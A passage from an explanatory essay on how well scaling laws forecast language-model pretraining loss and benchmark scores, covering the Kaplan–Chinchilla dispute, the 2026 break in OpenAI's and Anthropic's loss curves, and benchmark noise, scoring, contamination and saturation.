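Chance also affects the training itself, so two runs of the same recipe end at slightly different losses if they start from different random parameters or process the text in a different order. The speedrun's rules therefore require entrants to show statistically, from repeated runs, that their method reaches the target on average. Repeating runs is easy because each takes three minutes. Nobody repeats a run that takes three months, so for the largest models researchers see only one of a narrow range of possible losses.

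Researchers trust pretraining loss enough to base decisions on it. Weights & Biases, a company that makes software for tracking training runs, reports that the team behind OpenAI's GPT-4.5 relied on loss and perplexity rather than task benchmarks. The team sees pretraining as compression and reasons that a model can predict unseen text well only if it has found structure in the text.

### How small runs stand in for large ones

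A developer can afford only a few training runs at its largest scale, too few to learn from by experience alone. Small runs can stand in for them if loss depends on size in a regular way. The most widely used formula for this relationship is

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters in the model and D is the number of tokens in its training text. E is the loss that would remain with a model of unlimited size and unlimited data, because even a perfect predictor couldn't know which name an author was about to choose. The second term is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and the third is from limited data. Researchers find the constants E, A, B, α and β by fitting the formula to completed runs.

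Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind introduced this version in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022). They trained more than 400 models, with 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. Their estimates were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. For a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, these constants give a predicted loss of 1.69 + 0.084 + 0.163, or about 1.94 nats.

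Fifty small runs that each cost a thousandth as much as the final model add only 5% to its cost, and they give the team fifty exact outcomes before it commits most of the money. The outcomes are informative only if the small runs use the same kind of architecture, mixture of text and tuning method as the large one.

Small errors in the fitted curve also have fairly little effect on predictions for larger runs. Suppose that E is 1.8 and that the rest of the loss shrinks in proportion to computing power raised to the power −0.15. If the largest small run has a loss of 2.6, it is 0.8 nats above E. Using 10,000 times as much computing power would divide this gap by about four, giving a loss of 2.0. A team that had wrongly estimated the exponent as −0.16 would have predicted 1.98, an error of less than 1%.

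Percentage errors make such forecasts look better than they are, because most of the loss is a floor that no amount of computing power can remove. In this example, an error of 1% is 0.02 nats, or a tenth of the loss above the floor. The developer would have to double the computing power to lower the loss by that amount.

### Predictions checked against results

The best-known demonstration is in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). OpenAI fitted a curve with a constant floor to the losses of models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computing power. Shortly after GPT-4's training began, and without using any partial results from it, OpenAI predicted the model's final loss on the company's internal code. GPT-4's final loss was very close to the prediction. The report describes the accuracy as high but gives no figure for the error.

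The Chinese developer DeepSeek reported a similar success in *DeepSeek LLM* (2024). It used small experiments to predict accurately how well models trained with up to 1,000 times as much computing power would perform on held-out text.

In *Predictable Scale: Part II, Farseer* (2025), Li, Zheng and colleagues trained about 1,000 models, using roughly 3 million hours of processor time, and proposed a formula in which the benefit of extra data depends on model size. They tested it on larger models left out of the fit, including one with about 25 billion parameters. Its average error was about 0.5%, compared with about 2.7% for a formula of the kind Hoffmann and colleagues used. Testing on held-out models guards against the most obvious form of overfitting, but it is a weaker test than publishing a forecast before the run, because the researchers can still revise the formula after seeing the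 results.

Developers have published much less about their loss forecasts for the largest models of 2026. Microsoft AI (2026) describes the pretraining of its reasoning model MAI-Thinking-1 as "a simple scaling approach" that relies on repeated, experimentally tested improvements to architecture and data. This shows that the method is still in use, but not how accurate its forecasts are. Labs rarely share their losses, as Kaplan notes, and outsiders can check a forecast only if the developer publishes both the prediction and the result. The public evidence for very accurate forecasts at the largest scale therefore still comes largely from GPT-4.

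### How much of this is intuition?

Once a team has done its small runs, extrapolating from them takes no intuition. Anyone who can use the fitting software will get the same prediction, even someone who has never trained a model. In lens model terms, the environment is highly predictable, and the formula always weights the cues the same way.

Before the formula can be useful, people still have to decide which small runs to trust, how to tune each one, whether a wobble in the curve is a warning or just noise, and which of many possible changes to the recipe to test. A researcher who makes these choices every day and sees a clear result within hours has nearly ideal conditions for developing skilled intuition. But good results don't require much understanding. In *GLU Variants Improve Transformer* (2020), Noam Shazeer of Google tested several small changes to one component of a language model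 and found that some of them lowered perplexity. Developers later adopted one of these changes widely. Shazeer didn't explain why they worked and wrote that "we attribute their success, as all else, to divine benevolence." When experiments are this quick and cheap, a researcher can make progress by trying many ideas and keeping the ones that lower the loss, even if most of the guesses are wrong.

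Researchers are also starting to use formulas for some of the choices they still make by judgment. For a long time, they chose how to lower the learning rate during a run by habit and trial and error. In *A Multi-Power Law for Loss Curve Prediction Across Learning Rate Schedules* (2025), Luo, Wen, Hu and colleagues fitted a formula to loss curves from a few schedules and used it to predict the curves for schedules they had not tried. They then searched for the schedule with the lowest predicted final loss. This schedule beat the cosine schedule, a gradual decline that was the common choice at the time.

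### How precise feedback misled the field

In 2020, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues at OpenAI drew the wrong conclusion from hundreds of exact measurements. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, they studied how a developer should divide a larger computing budget between a bigger model and more training text. Their trends fitted the data closely over more than seven orders of magnitude, and they concluded that the best model size grows in proportion to the computing budget raised to the power 0.73. By that rule, a developer with 100 times the computing budget should make the model about 29 times larger and use only about 3.5 times as much text.

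Two years later, Hoffmann and colleagues concluded instead that model size and data should grow at about the same rate, so a hundredfold increase in computing power calls for ten times the parameters and ten times the data.

One can derive the split from their formula. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, so computing power C is roughly 6ND. Adding 1% to either N or D therefore costs the same. The budget is best divided when both additions reduce the loss equally, which happens when

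αA/N^α = βB/D^β

Combining this with C = 6ND shows that the best N grows as C^(β/(α+β)). If α and β are equal, the exponent is one half, and the model and its data should grow in equal proportion.

To test their conclusion, Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens of text. DeepMind had used about the same amount of computation to train its earlier model Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters, on 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla had a lower loss and did better on a large majority of benchmark tasks.

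The earlier advice had already influenced expensive decisions. Brown, Mann and colleagues cited the 2020 analysis in their GPT-3 paper, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), as the reason for training much larger models on many fewer tokens than was usual. They also reported that loss kept following the predicted power law for another two orders of magnitude, with only small deviations. The forecast was accurate, but OpenAI could not tell from it that a smaller model trained for longer would have done better with the same compute, because the company saw results only for the training runs it chose.

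Later researchers found several causes of the disagreement. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (Pearce and Song, 2024) traced much of it to how the OpenAI team counted parameters, which left out the embeddings, the table that converts each token into numbers the model can process. In a small model with six layers, a width of 512 and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the embeddings have about 26 million parameters and the rest of the model about 19 million. In GPT-3, the embeddings make up less than half a percent of the total. Omitting them makes small models look much smaller than they are but barely changes the count for large ones, so the best model size seems to grow faster with compute than it really does. When Pearce and Song simulated the Chinchilla analysis using the OpenAI team's smaller models and way of counting, they got an exponent close to the 2020 one.

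In *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024), Porian, Wortsman, Jitsev and colleagues reproduced the OpenAI result on two datasets and then corrected the procedure one part at a time. The original experiment had ignored the compute used by the model's last layer and had not adjusted the training settings to suit each model's size. Its warmup, the opening period in which the learning rate rises gradually, was also too long for small models. Once they fixed all three problems, they closely matched the Chinchilla result. Hoffmann and colleagues had suspected that the discrepancy came from how the OpenAI team lowered the learning rate, but Porian and colleagues found that careful handling of this was not essential.

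All of these errors changed steadily with model size, so they changed the slope of the fitted line without scattering the points around it. More runs of the same kind would only have made researchers more certain of the wrong slope. Although the feedback was fast and exact, this was a wicked environment in Kahneman and Klein's narrower sense.

The Chinchilla analysis had an error too. One of Hoffmann and colleagues' three methods, the one based on the formula, gave a slightly different split from the others. In *Chinchilla Scaling: A replication attempt* (2024), Besiroglu, Erdil, Barnett and You recovered the data points from a published chart, refitted the formula, and found that the original constants fitted the data poorly. The stated margins of error were also far too narrow for a study of about 400 runs. A member of the Chinchilla team then explained that the fitting software had stopped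 too early. The corrected constants bring the formula-based method into line with the other two and reduce the predicted difference in loss between Gopher and Chinchilla from about 0.06 nats to less than 0.03.

DeepSeek found that the best split of compute between model size and data depends on the training text. When the company moved from an early version of its dataset to a better one, the exponent for model size rose from 0.45 to 0.52.

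This history partly supports the feedback account. The field corrected a mistaken belief within about two years because a rival team could test the neglected alternative and measure the result precisely. But fast, precise feedback did not prevent the mistake, since it was available only after someone trained the kind of model that the accepted rule advised against.

### The break in trend of 2026

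On November 22, 2026, Pachocki published the log-perplexity of 13 base models (models before post-training) that OpenAI had trained since GPT-3.5, all measured on the same held-out sample of the company's code. He proposed that developers agree on common limits for this number and cross each limit only after they had become better at understanding and monitoring their models.

OpenAI's losses hardly changed for years. Mowshowitz points out there was little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. The losses then fell sharply. 机器之心 reports losses of 0.904 for GPT-4o, 0.902 for o3 and 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra, the strongest model OpenAI had released by November 2026. An unreleased model had reached 0.732.

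Cotra and Denain put the break in February 2026, leaving the unreleased model out of the calculation. A forecaster who extended their old line, at 0.022 a year, from February to November would have expected a fall of about 0.02. The new line falls by 0.156 a year, or about 0.12 over the same period, so the forecast would have been wrong by 0.1, roughly fifty times the measurement uncertainty in the example above. The sevenfold ratio between the two rates is less certain. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report, METR puts it between four and ten, depending on how one fits the trend.

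gw, a contributor to the online forum LessWrong, thinks that ordinary events at OpenAI explain most of the break. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), gw argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and so had accumulated untried research and unused computing power. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had described a model code-named Spud, from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this view, the company fixed its problems, applied the accumulated improvements together and then trained a few progressively larger models. gw offers this as a baseline for judging other explanations, not as established fact.

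The backlog theory fits the long flat stretch before 2026 well. If it is the main cause, OpenAI's losses should soon start falling more slowly as the backlog runs out. If the company has instead become permanently faster at finding improvements, perhaps because AI now does more of the research, the steep decline could continue. The unreleased model's lower loss could come from either the last of the backlog or a lasting acceleration.

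Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, worries that the curve's shape comes from how OpenAI measured it. Mowshowitz doubts this but says it is possible, and notes that OpenAI admits to having little held-out data. A small sample is unlikely to have produced the break by chance. Even with only 100,000 tokens and a standard deviation of 3 nats per token, the standard error would be about 0.01, far below the drop from 0.902 to 0.761, and every model was tested on the same text.

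A systematic bias is harder to rule out. Ord points out that newer models train more heavily on code, so a test made of code may exaggerate their general progress. Ivanov checked 19 models with downloadable weights for this problem and found that their perplexities on web pages, code and miscellaneous text were strongly correlated, which suggests that the choice of text matters little. But Ivanov combined three datasets for each kind of text. The results for single datasets did not always agree so well, and OpenAI's chart uses code from just one company.

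Part of the dispute concerns tokenizers, the programs that divide text into tokens. When OpenAI released GPT-4o, it replaced the tokenizer used for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with one that had a larger vocabulary, and Mowshowitz reports a concern that the chart doesn't correct for the change. O'Shei (2026) explains in *Perplexity cannot serve as a frontier safety gate* that loss figures depend on the tokenizer even when the models are equally good. Suppose two models assign the same probability to a passage, for a total error of 200 nats. The loss is 0.8 nats per token if the tokenizer divides the passage into 250 tokens, but 1.0 if it produces 200 longer ones.

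A larger vocabulary usually produces fewer, longer tokens, so the change would have made GPT-4o look worse than it was compared with GPT-4. This could have hidden some progress and made the early part of the curve too flat, but it can't explain a drop in 2026, because OpenAI made the change in 2024. Dividing the total error by the number of characters or bytes avoids the problem, and Ivanov made an adjustment of this kind before comparing models. If Ivanov had not adjusted for the tokenizer, doing so might have reduced the sevenfold ratio but would not have removed the break.

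### Anthropic's curve

Anthropic replied on December 4 with a curve of its own. The values below come from 机器之心's account of the chart.

| Model | Date | Pretraining loss |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 1 | March 2023 | 0.313 |
| Claude 3 Opus | February 2024 | 0.295 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 0.279 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 0.250 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | August 2026 | 0.248 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | September 2026 | 0.243 |
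| Internal model | August 2026 | 0.238 |
| Internal model | September 2026 | 0.231 |
| Internal model | November 2026 | 0.225 |

These numbers are much lower than OpenAI's, but that doesn't mean Anthropic's models predict better. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) explains that each company uses its own data and units, so only the shapes of the curves are comparable.

Anthropic's loss fell by about 0.020 a year from Claude 1 to Mythos Preview. Over the next seven months, up to the best internal model, it fell at a rate of about 0.043 a year. Part of this apparent acceleration may be because the last point is an unreleased model, while the earlier points include only models Anthropic made available. Claude Fable 5.2, its strongest released model, has a loss of 0.237, compared with 0.225 for the internal one. Techkoll reports that METR thinks Anthropic's loss, like OpenAI's,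 seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though less clearly. METR suggests that this difference is partly because OpenAI's curve was nearly flat before 2026, unlike Anthropic's.

This gives some support to the backlog theory. A general change in how fast the field improves should have affected both companies, but the sharpest break occurred at the one that had fallen behind on pretraining. Two companies are too few to be conclusive, and Anthropic may have had a milder acceleration for other reasons.

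### Predicting a run and predicting a year

The break does not mean that scaling laws failed, because they forecast planned runs, not progress from year to year. For a fixed recipe, one can write the law as

L = E + k × C^−γ

where C is the computing power and k and γ are constants that depend on the recipe. Before a planned run, the team estimates E, k and γ from small models and chooses C itself. Someone forecasting the lowest loss of next year has to guess C, k and γ.

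Improvements to recipes can matter more than size. According to 机器之心, McCandlish said that most of the Claude models released in 2026 used fewer than 10^26 arithmetic operations in training, often far fewer, and that outsiders had tended to overestimate the figure. Kaplan attributes most of the recent gains in capability to better algorithms. If γ is 0.15, a new method that lowers k by 10% helps as much as doubling the computing power, but researchers can't test such a method in small runs until someone invents it.

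OpenAI's chart shows loss against the date, so it combines both kinds of progress. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, would like to see the same losses plotted against computing power. Larger runs would explain the break if the recent models lay on the same curve as the older ones, but if they lay well below it, OpenAI must have improved its recipe.

Feedback is also much scarcer for forecasts by year than for forecasts from small runs to large ones. A team can complete hundreds of small runs before one large one, but OpenAI's chart has 13 points from about four years, and they are not independent because new models reuse much of what worked in old ones. Even with a fixed dataset and target loss, records in the NanoGPT speedrun have arrived in bursts. Researchers measure loss just as precisely for both kinds of forecast, so precise measurement alone does not make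 a quantity easy to predict.

Developers have had good reason to measure their own loss honestly, because they use it to decide what to build. An agreed limit would give them a reason to distort it. Kaplan warns that a developer could make its loss look worse without weakening the finished product, for example by changing how it lowers the learning rate at the end of pretraining. Ivanov gives the extreme case of a model that never produces the letter Z. It assigns zero probability to every word containing that letter, so its perplexity is infinite, but it could still be extremely capable. Customers don't pay for low pretraining loss, so a developer that wanted to stay under a limit could distort the measurement without losing much business.

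## Capabilities: noisy scores on tests that keep changing

A developer who has forecast a model's pretraining loss still has to forecast what the model will be able to do. Loss helps, and Kaplan writes that researchers can use it to predict how strong a model will be after pretraining. But a benchmark score also depends on which questions the test contains, how the test scores answers, and what the developer does to the model after pretraining. These factors make the score harder to forecast, and also harder to learn from, because a surprising score has several possible explanations. Slow feedback is rarely the problem, since a model can usually answer a few hundred short questions within hours.

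### What chance does to a score

Suppose that a model has an even chance of answering each of 200 questions correctly. The standard error of its score is

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 200) ≈ 0.035

or 3.5 percentage points. About one time in twenty, the model will score below 43% or above 57% purely by luck. If researchers test two such models independently, the standard error of the difference between them is √2 times as large, or 5 points. Giving both models the same questions helps, as it does with loss. If the models disagree on only 20% of the questions, the error falls to about 3.2 points.

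Errors this large can mislead researchers. If an idea really raises the score by two points and the standard error is 5 points, the new model will still score lower than the old one about a third of the time, and the researcher may drop a good idea. Reducing the standard error of a single score to half a point would take 10,000 questions. The loss measurement in the earlier example used 10 million tokens, and each token gave a graded error, whereas each test question is only marked right or wrong.

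Chance during training adds to the noise. For *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) trained 20 one-billion-parameter models. Ten differed only in their random starting parameters and ten only in the order of the training text. They also tested copies of the models saved during training. On ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, the scores of a model's last 30 saved copies ranged over 1.7 points, although training had almost finished and the questions were the same each time. Benchmarks whose scores varied more between these late copies also tended to vary more between whole training runs, so a developer can estimate the noise from a single run.

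How researchers set up a test can affect a score more than chance does. In November 2026 ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the reasoning test ARC-AGI-3, verified a score of 100% for GPT-6.2 Astra in a setup adapted for OpenAI's models. In the standard setup the same model scored 70.3%. A forecast of 75% would have been off by about 5 points or by 25, depending on which result counted. If a capability is what a model can do in its best setup, the standard score understated this one by almost 30 points, and nobody could have known that from the standard test alone.

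METR runs into several of these problems with its time horizon, the length of task, measured in the time a skilled person needs, that a model completes half the time. To estimate it, METR fits an S-shaped curve to the model's results:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log h − log t)))

Here p is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, h is the horizon, and β sets how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. In March 2026 the suite had about 230 tasks from about 80 families of similar tasks, and models typically tried each one eight times. Extra attempts reduce the random variation in each task's result but not the uncertainty from the choice of tasks in the suite. As METR (2026) explains, the choice of tasks is the main source of uncertainty, and the true horizon could often be twice the estimate or half of it.

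A model's estimated horizon can fall when its results improve. Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model with an estimated horizon of 12 hours, failed a few tasks that take people only minutes. The formula can fit such failures only by making the curve shallower, which raises the predicted success on very long tasks. When METR recalculated as if the model had passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, the horizon fell to 9 hours.

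### From probabilities to marks

Loss changes gradually because it is an average of probabilities. Most benchmarks give a mark only for a correct answer, and this can turn gradual improvement into a sudden jump. Suppose that an answer is ten tokens long, that every token must be right, and that the model has the same chance on each. Its expected score is that chance raised to the tenth power:

| Chance of getting each token right | Expected score |
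|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.1% |
| 0.70 | 2.8% |
| 0.80 | 11% |
| 0.90 | 35% |
| 0.95 | 60% |
| 0.99 | 90% |

A large improvement from 0.50 to 0.70 would raise a model's correct answers on a 200-question test only from about zero to five or six. A much smaller improvement, from 0.90 to 0.95, adds 25 percentage points to the score.

The rule also magnifies forecasting errors. In this example the score equals e^(−10L), where L is the loss per token on the answers. A forecast of L that missed by 0.02 nats would be excellent, but at a token accuracy of 0.90 that error moves the predicted score from 35% to about 43% or 29%.

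GPT-3's accuracy on three-digit addition jumped from under 1% to 8% and then 80% as the model got larger. If each answer has three digits and the model gets each one right independently, those scores correspond to digit accuracies of less than 22%, then 43% and 93%, a fairly steady climb given how much larger the last model was. Real errors on neighboring digits are not independent, so the calculation is rough, but it suggests that a good part of the jump came from giving no credit for partly correct answers.

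Multiple-choice tests have a different problem, because a model's mark depends on whether it gives the correct option a higher probability than each of the wrong ones. Suppose a small model gives the correct option a probability of 4% and the most probable wrong option 3%, with most of the rest going to words that are not among the options. A larger model gives them 20% and 25%. The correct answer has become five times more probable, and the loss on it has halved, but the larger model gets the question wrong. To forecast the score, a researcher would have to predict the probabilities of a few particular wrong answers, and average loss contains very little information about those. Schaeffer and colleagues studied five model families and twelve benchmarks, and found that each step of the calculation, from the probability of the correct answer to the final mark, weakened the relationship between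 performance and computing power.

If marking causes much of the trouble, forecasts should improve when researchers score the probability of the correct answer directly. Heineman and colleagues tested this by fitting scaling laws to models with about a billion parameters or fewer and predicting the results of one with 13 billion. They compared the usual score with the probability the model assigned to the reference answer, adjusted for the answer's length.

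| Benchmark | Error in forecasting the usual score | Error in forecasting the answer's probability measure |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school math problems) | 38.6% | 5.9% |
| MBPP (short programs) | 23.6% | 1.0% |
| ARC Challenge (science questions) | 9.7% | 2.1% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 4.3% | 0.4% |
| HellaSwag (choosing how a passage continues) | 1.4% | 1.0% |
| Jeopardy (quiz questions) | 3.5% | 18.6% |
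| SQuAD (questions about a passage) | 7.6% | 27.8% |
| Average over 30 benchmarks | 2.3% | 0.4% |

The improvement was largest where small models score close to zero, as in mathematics and programming. The error fell for 73% of the benchmarks but grew considerably for some, such as SQuAD, so strict scoring can't be the only cause of bad forecasts.

The same change helped with a common decision, choosing between two sets of training text by training a small model on each. When the team counted correct answers on a set of competition mathematics problems, comparing two models with 150 million parameters identified the better of two models with a billion parameters only 51% of the time, about the same as chance. When the team used the probability measure, the small models were right 90% of the time. A researcher who spent a year comparing small models by their correct answers would have learned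 almost nothing about these problems, even though the models' outputs contained the information.

The probability a model assigns to the reference answer is easier to predict than its ability to solve the problem, but forecasters care about ability, and the two can differ. A model can assign a fairly high probability to a textbook solution without being able to produce a correct one itself, and it can solve a problem by a different method from the reference answer's.

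### Separating signal from noise

A noisy benchmark can still be useful if models' scores on it differ enough. Heineman and colleagues measured each benchmark's signal, the gap between the best and worst scores in a group of similar-sized models, and divided it by the noise, the variation in scores among copies of a model saved late in training, with both taken relative to the average score. HellaSwag had little noise, but the models' scores were so close together that their ranking was still uncertain. ARC Challenge had a lot of noise but also large differences between models. The ratio of signal to noise accounted for about 63% of the variation between benchmarks in how often results from small models identified the right training text. Neither signal nor noise alone was related to how often they did so.

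Adding questions doesn't always raise this ratio. MMLU covers 57 subjects, and a selection of 16 had a better ratio than the full test and made decisions 2.6 percentage points more reliable. One possible reason is that some subjects have faulty questions. Of the 20 subjects where an earlier audit had found errors in at least 5% of questions, 10 were among the 20 with the worst ratios. Chance alone would produce an overlap of about seven, so this is weak evidence. Dropping the noisy subjects also changes what the test covers, so it isn't a solution for a developer who cares about one of them.

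### How often scores follow loss

In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) examined how often scores become irregular. They used results from an earlier project that had tested language models on 46 tasks, and found that scores followed a simple curve as loss fell on only 18 of them (39%). On the others, scores got worse as loss improved, rose and then fell, jumped suddenly, varied too much to show a clear curve, or showed no trend.

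Seemingly harmless changes could reverse a conclusion. In one comparison, as loss fell, models trained on a text collection called RedPajama seemed to improve their answers sooner than models trained on another collection, C4. The order flipped when the team measured loss on program code instead of C4's web text. Results on the same task could also differ between laboratories. CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday reasoning, had an erratic curve in one project and a clean one in another. The two projects differed in details such as the number of answer choices. BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, had no visible trend in one project because its models covered too narrow a range of losses.

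That last case is a reason not to treat the 39% as a fixed property of capabilities. A narrow range of models, a small test or a poorly chosen formula can hide a regular relationship. Lourie, Hu and Cho relied on data from two existing projects, and they acknowledge that better methods may remove some of the difficulty.

Badly tuned small models may be one reason benchmark scores are hard to forecast. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, fitted scaling laws for loss to models with only 4 million to 34 million parameters. When they tried four combinations of training settings at each size and kept the best, they found no scaling law. With 64 combinations a law appeared, and with 256 it was accurate. Small models were much more sensitive to their settings than large ones. They argue that forecasts of benchmark scores have the same problem, and that it is worse there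 because the scores also depend on later training stages and on the tests themselves.

They also rely on a more encouraging finding by other researchers that models trained on the same text to the same loss have the same capabilities, even if they differ in size, architecture or tokenizer. This fits the RedPajama example, where the text differed. It also limits what a developer can learn from its own history. Companies keep changing their training text because better text is one of their main ways of improving a model, and each change may alter how well a model with a given loss will do on the next test.

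### Equal loss, unequal capability

Post-training further weakens the connection between loss and capabilities. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) points out that two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, had almost the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and it attributes much of the gain to reinforcement learning. Epoch AI, the research group that compiles the index, puts o3 slightly lower, at 147. The best scores on the index have risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so a gap of 20 to 22 points represents about a year and a half of progress at the frontier, which a forecast based on loss would have missed entirely.

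The three Claude Sonnet models with equal loss also differed in capability, and Mowshowitz concludes that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and the move to reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer. Ivanov estimates from a formula for open-weight models that index scores rose by 6.9 points a year among models with the same loss (95% interval 4.8 to 9.0). The best open-weight models improved by 13.3 points a year overall, so about half of the progress would have happened without any fall in loss. Ivanov isn't sure that the result applies to the leading companies' closed models.

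Pachocki, by contrast, argues that the many methods developers apply after pretraining mostly harness intelligence that pretraining has already produced. This is compatible with the o3 result, since reinforcement learning might only make existing abilities usable. But where an ability originated matters little for forecasting. A researcher in 2024 who knew GPT-4o's loss exactly would still have had to guess how much of its latent ability a new training method would make usable.

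In 2026, by contrast, OpenAI's loss began to fall about seven times faster, but according to Techkoll, neither Epoch's index nor a similar one built by METR shows a break in trend at that time. Megan Kinniment and two colleagues at METR proposed an explanation in a research note on December 5. Models differ in how accurately they predict the next token, which loss measures, and in how well they use many output tokens together, for example by working through a problem, noticing a mistake and trying again. Both indices let models write at length, so improvement in the second skill can raise scores while loss hardly changes. They suggest that the balance between the two skills has varied across OpenAI's models over time.

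This explanation accounts for 2024 and 2025, when scores rose and loss stayed flat. To account for 2026, it must also assume that gains from using tokens well slowed at about the time loss began to fall faster, because otherwise the indices would not have stayed on trend. That could have happened if OpenAI moved people and computing power from post-training back to pretraining, which would also fit the theory that the company had a backlog of pretraining improvements. METR calls such notes unfinished and reviews them less than its reports, so for now the explanation is a hypothesis. If it is right, forecasters also need to track how well models use tokens, which no one yet measures as cleanly as loss.

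### Tests that wear out

Forecasters could learn to allow for noise and odd marking rules if they had the same test for long enough, but they seldom do. Epoch AI says that benchmarks tend to saturate, meaning that the best models score near the maximum, within one to three years. The best score on Epoch's own FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems, was about 5% when the test appeared in July 2025. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version, according to the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI.

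A forecaster can learn little in that time. A company that releases a major model every three months produces about five results in 14 months. Scores near zero or near the maximum are not very informative, because models of quite different ability get almost the same score there. That leaves perhaps three results for learning how fast scores on this test rise as models improve. The forecaster must then largely start over with the next test, which has different questions and whose scores may begin to climb at once or only after two more generations of models.

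Some lessons carry over from one test to the next. Anyone who has watched scores on several difficult tests rise from almost nothing to saturation within two years has reason to expect the next test to saturate quickly too. But knowing how long tests last doesn't help much with predicting what a particular model will score next month.

New tests are also becoming more expensive to build. When METR described its suite in March 2026, no task in it would have taken a person more than 30 hours, and the suite was close to saturation. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that these capabilities were also becoming harder to measure. To calibrate a task, METR prefers to time people doing it, which for the longest tasks means paying skilled workers for days. If nobody has completed the task, a researcher estimates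 the time. METR calculates that 80% of these estimates are within a factor of four of the true length, and that 80% of single timed attempts are within a factor of three. Feedback therefore becomes scarcer and less exact as models improve, which is the opposite of what happens with loss.

### What a high score means

An exact forecast of a model's test score can still be a poor forecast of its ability. One reason is contamination, when test questions or their solutions get into the model's training data. The model may then reproduce answers it could not have worked out.

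METR found a possible case of contamination when it recalculated horizons using only tasks that it had kept private. Most models' horizons changed by 5% to 10%, but Opus 4.6's dropped from 12 hours to a little over 7 because the model had done unusually well on the public tasks. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of them. Almost all of the difference came from RE-Bench, a group of five public tasks in machine-learning research, and Opus 4.6 is also strong on other tasks of that type. METR couldn't be certain what had happened, but it suspects that the drop mainly shows how much a few tasks can change the result.

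Developers can also train toward a test without copying its questions. Epoch AI acknowledges that its index may overrate some models because developers can optimize for particular benchmarks, and it cites some evidence that makers of open-weight models do this more aggressively. Another of its analyses fits the idea that models improve at what developers train them to do. Three measures of capability began rising faster around the time reasoning models arrived, but a fourth, based on WeirdML V2, did not. In that test, a model has only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that recent reinforcement learning had not focused on such restricted conditions. A forecaster who expected the faster trend on all programming tests would have been too optimistic about WeirdML V2.

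Coding benchmarks offer a more direct check on construct validity, because people who maintain software can judge whether they would use the result. SWE-bench Verified gives a model real bug reports and marks each repair correct if the program then passes a set of tests. METR reports in one of its *Notes* that maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the passing repairs written by recent AI agents. If that proportion held for a model that scored 80%, maintainers would accept only about 40% of its repairs. METR adds that this is not a fixed limit on the agents' ability, because they might do better with more human help or a better setup.

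*Measuring what Matters* (Bean et al., 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences and found recurring weaknesses in how researchers define an ability, choose tasks to represent it and score the results. Only about 16% of the studies used statistical methods to compare models. Readers of the rest therefore could not tell whether a difference in scores was larger than chance would produce, let alone whether it reflected the ability the benchmark was meant to measure.

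Contamination and low construct validity are worse than noise for someone trying to develop good judgment, because only noise averages out over enough tests.

### Which condition fails

Several formulas have predicted capabilities well. If capabilities were irregular in themselves, formulas would predict them about as badly as people do. Before GPT-4 finished training, OpenAI registered forecasts of its performance on HumanEval, a set of programming problems. OpenAI based the forecasts on models that used at most a thousandth of GPT-4's computing power, left out the 15 hardest problems and divided the rest into six groups by difficulty. The GPT-4 technical report describes the forecast for one group as very accurate and the others as almost as good, except that GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest problems. OpenAI predicted the average logarithm of the pass rate, which avoids some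 of the abrupt changes that ordinary scoring produces. According to the same report, GPT-4 also reversed the trend on a task called Hindsight Neglect, on which earlier models had got worse as they grew.

In *How Predictable Are Large Language Model Capabilities?*, Ye, Fu and colleagues (2023) collected 56,143 results from BIG-bench, a large suite of tasks contributed by many researchers, and trained a small neural network to predict results it had not seen. The network accounted for more than 95% of the variation, with a typical error of less than 5 points. When they withheld all results for chosen model families on chosen tasks, it still accounted for 86%. It did nearly as well on tasks known for sudden jumps in score as on the others, partly because it could learn from similar models that had already made the jump.

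Those percentages make the predictions look better than they are, because much of the variation is between easy tasks and hard ones. A typical error of almost 5 points is also large compared with the difference between two competing models. Ye and colleagues found larger models harder to predict, although people usually most want to know the largest model's score in advance. Still, the network's success on withheld combinations means that the scores contained patterns.

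Trends over time can be steadier than the measurements behind them. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis posted under a pseudonym, allowed for uncertainty in how long each task takes a person. A consistent error in those times could make a model's horizon 2.3 times too high or too low. But the doubling time, the time the best horizon takes to double, changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. An error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor doesn't change the growth rate. The doubling time would be wrong if the error grew with task length, for instance because METR had recruited more skilled people for the harder tasks. ErnestScribbler lacked the data to check this.

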